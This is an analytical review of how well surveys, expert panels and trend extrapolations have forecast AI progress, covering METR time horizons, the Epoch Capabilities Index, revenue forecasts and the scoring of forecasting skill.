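People who followed AI closely did better in the AI Digest survey for 2025, which Epoch AI analysed with its organisers. Most of the 421 respondents had found it through social media or a newsletter, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

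| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
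| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, though late respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3's 25% score on FrontierMath while the survey was open. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high computer security scores because they might attract unwelcome attention. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but faults in the test, which OpenAI later found in an audit, may have accounted for some of the gap.

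The survey's respondents did worse on effects outside the tests. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but tripling it, as the more optimistic respondents expected, would still have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risks in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy, and 30% in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

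### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts whom they chose because policymakers would be likely to consult them, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already reached or nearly reached several of the levels that the experts expected later:

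| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The programming result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which the new model solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The FrontierMath result is much stronger evidence that the experts were too cautious. Only 23% of them had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

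In August and September 2025, the expert panel LEAP estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2040 figure above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%.

Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the seven problems, perhaps within a year and a half. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. Those with low forecasts replied that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, that Olympiad questions can be solved with known techniques, and that current AI could not produce deep new concepts. Events in autumn 2026 badly weakened the last argument. The slow pace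 of human mathematicians was a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it became a poor guide once a company could put 10,000 agents on a problem.

The panel's question has no official answer yet, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's forecasts.

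The median expert's 10% for 2027 was therefore too high for the question as written, though it underestimated the chance that AI would solve one of the problems by then. If Clay accepts a solution with substantial help from AI before the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% will get a Brier score of 0.36 and the median expert's 20% a worse score of 0.64. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will score almost perfectly even though an AI solved one of the problems in 2026, so a good Brier score can reflect careful reading of the rules as well as insight into AI.

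Forecasters on the panel have revised their views only slightly since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey that repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

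The same survey shows that forecasters can expect a trend to end without any sign that it is ending. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies that the next doubling or so would take about three years. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

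### How the time horizon works

These task lengths come from METR, the organisation that ran the trials with software developers. METR has skilled people complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. This horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and the model may take much more or less time.

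GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to complete half of the tasks that take people that long. Its 80% horizon was about 25 minutes. A curve through these two points implies that it would complete roughly a quarter of tasks that take people nine hours.

METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For later models, it doubled about every four months. Extending these trends from GPT-5's 25 minutes gives forecasts of 61 and 119 minutes for May 2026, but the best model reached 186. Both forecasts were too low, though the one from the faster trend was much closer. This is a rough test because it compares only two models, and METR changed its set of tasks in between.

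Todd, who writes about AI and also sits on the panel, found it hard to choose between the two trends in early 2025 because it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between them. He expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached about 40% by the end of 2025. A forecaster who extends a trend must first choose which years to include, just as observers had to choose a baseline for AlphaFold.

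### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A time horizon depends on one collection of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines scores from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. A model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then have comparable values of C even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests.

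This formula also explains a common forecasting mistake, which is to extend benchmark percentages in a straight line. A score cannot go above 100%, so steady growth in capability produces slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again. The logarithm of the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) grows steadily. On FrontierMath the best score rose from 2.0% to 40.7% during 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Nine more months at that rate would have brought the score to about 91%, while a straight line through the percentages would have given 70%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%.

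That success was picked in hindsight, and the same reasoning can fail. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted about 90% on SWE-bench Verified because scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of such a curve. The highest score that year was 80.9%. The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model can answer every question correctly, which is untrue when a benchmark has faulty questions.

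Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale had grown by 0.55 units a year. To check the scale against METR's results, they used a random sample of about 60% of the shared models to link capability to time horizons, then tested the link on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but this is an easier test than predicting the results of future models. They also extended their trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

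Epoch AI publishes the index on a different numerical scale, on which the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set about two months before. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken a little over four months, so it came about two months early. This is tiny by the method AI Impacts uses for jumps in technology. In the same autumn AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations, so a very large breakthrough in one field can coincide with a modest gain in an average of many benchmarks.

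Some evidence also suggests that the trend has become steeper. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's scores on a similar index. METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence.

### The case against exponential growth

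In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which each month would bring a smaller gain than the last.

The curve fitted the 15 models more closely than METR's exponential did. However, the researchers measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted the horizon's logarithm, and the researchers acknowledged that the two results were not directly comparable. Errors on the original scale depend mostly on the few models with the longest horizons, so a curve can appear to fit well overall just by fitting those.

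New results have ruled out that curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its steepest point, which on this curve came two months before the release of GPT-5. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could hardly have been much above four and a half hours. By May 2026 the best model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the ratio between its two horizons was similar to GPT-5's, its 50% horizon was well over ten hours.

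Ge and colleagues' second argument is harder to dismiss. They suggest that overall capability is the product of separate technologies, each of which grows quickly and then levels off. Training on ever more text drove the early gains, and training models to reason in writing drove later ones. They prove that the combined growth can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving, but must flatten when they stop. On this view, the smooth trend is a sequence of breakthroughs, and extending it assumes that researchers will find the next one in time.

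Their version of this model put the steepest point for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found no general slowdown, though five months is a short time in which to detect one. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend may therefore be sound for work that a program can check but misleading for much other work.

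### The data behind the trends

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Many forecasts assume that more computing power will bring longer time horizons, but only seven of the 62 important systems in the audit had both an estimate of their training computation and a 50% horizon. Companies had not disclosed the computation for most closed models, and none of the 35 openly available models had a horizon. METR had produced 73% of the substantive measurements, so a mistake in its tasks or methods would affect most of the evidence, however many models it tested.

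Part of the apparent acceleration could also come from METR's revision of its test. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its tasks. When the horizon doubled on the old version, it rose about 2.3-fold on the new one. The change of version alone would therefore shorten a seven-month doubling time to just under six months, though seven models are too few for a precise correction.

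ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts, and treats that average as exact. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. The rate would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

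Some tenfold increases in a model's time horizon are much harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A small improvement could therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger one. This casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part, and if anything makes the recent gains more impressive.

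### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Accurate forecasts of a benchmark are useful for planning only if the benchmark tracks something that matters outside it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the Epoch index implied a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

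If the trend doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months, which would be a serious correction to the forecast but would not change its direction. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would be more damaging to the forecast. OpenAI's own figures still show rapid progress. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. As agents improve, staff may give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is.

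Forecasters have underestimated some effects of AI outside benchmark tests and overestimated others. Their revenue forecasts were far too low in 2025 and again in 2026, when superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December and the companies passed $100 billion in July. They overestimated public concern, but most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, according to Todd. Revenue can grow this fast while the wider economy hardly changes, because even $100 billion is a very small part of world output. Benchmark gains reach different parts of the economy at different speeds, so forecasts that assume a single speed will be mostly wrong.

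### Skill or optimism

In April 2025 a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), scored its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. That error is much smaller than those of most experts on the panel, though the scenario underestimated revenue.

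Todd similarly finds that the heads of AI companies have recently been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else expected too little. But he covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, when anyone who tends to expect fast progress would have done well. People with the same tendency made terrible forecasts about driverless cars.

The 2022 tournament gives another reason to suspect that optimism, rather than insight, explains some accurate AI forecasts. Its domain experts expected more progress in AI than the superforecasters did and were closer to the truth. They also expected more progress in climate technology, but on that subject they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Different specialists may have answered the two sets of questions,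 so this does not show that the AI experts were merely optimistic. Their better scores on four AI questions do not show special insight either.

Forecasters who are skilled at recognising breakthroughs give real ones a higher probability than false ones before the matter is settled. Suppose two of ten announced breakthroughs are real. An enthusiast who gives all ten a 90% chance is right about the two real ones but has an average Brier score of 0.65, where lower is better. A sceptic who gives all ten a 10% chance scores 0.17, but hasn't distinguished the real ones from the false ones either. Someone who gives the real ones 70% and the others 10% scores about 0.03. Only the third forecaster has shown skill, and detecting it requires a record of forecasts on both real and false breakthroughs.

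No forecaster discussed here has published a long record of that kind. Hassabis came close on one important question. About 20 months after he spoke, an AI solved a Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, which press reports after his forecast had linked to DeepMind. But OpenAI's system solved it, and Hassabis could see unpublished research at his own company. The Google veteran Eric Schmidt also foresaw rapid progress in mathematics. One good forecast from each is not enough to distinguish skill from inside information or luck, especially when people remember successful predictions and forget the others.

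The AI Digest survey had many more participants, and those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected them later. A participant's general view of AI's future evidently gave little advantage in forecasting a single year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts and the lack of independent checks on influential models among the field's main weaknesses. AI may make it cheaper to build a record of resolved forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, at far less cost than a team of superforecasters. Researchers don't yet know how much of that accuracy holds on less ordinary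 questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.
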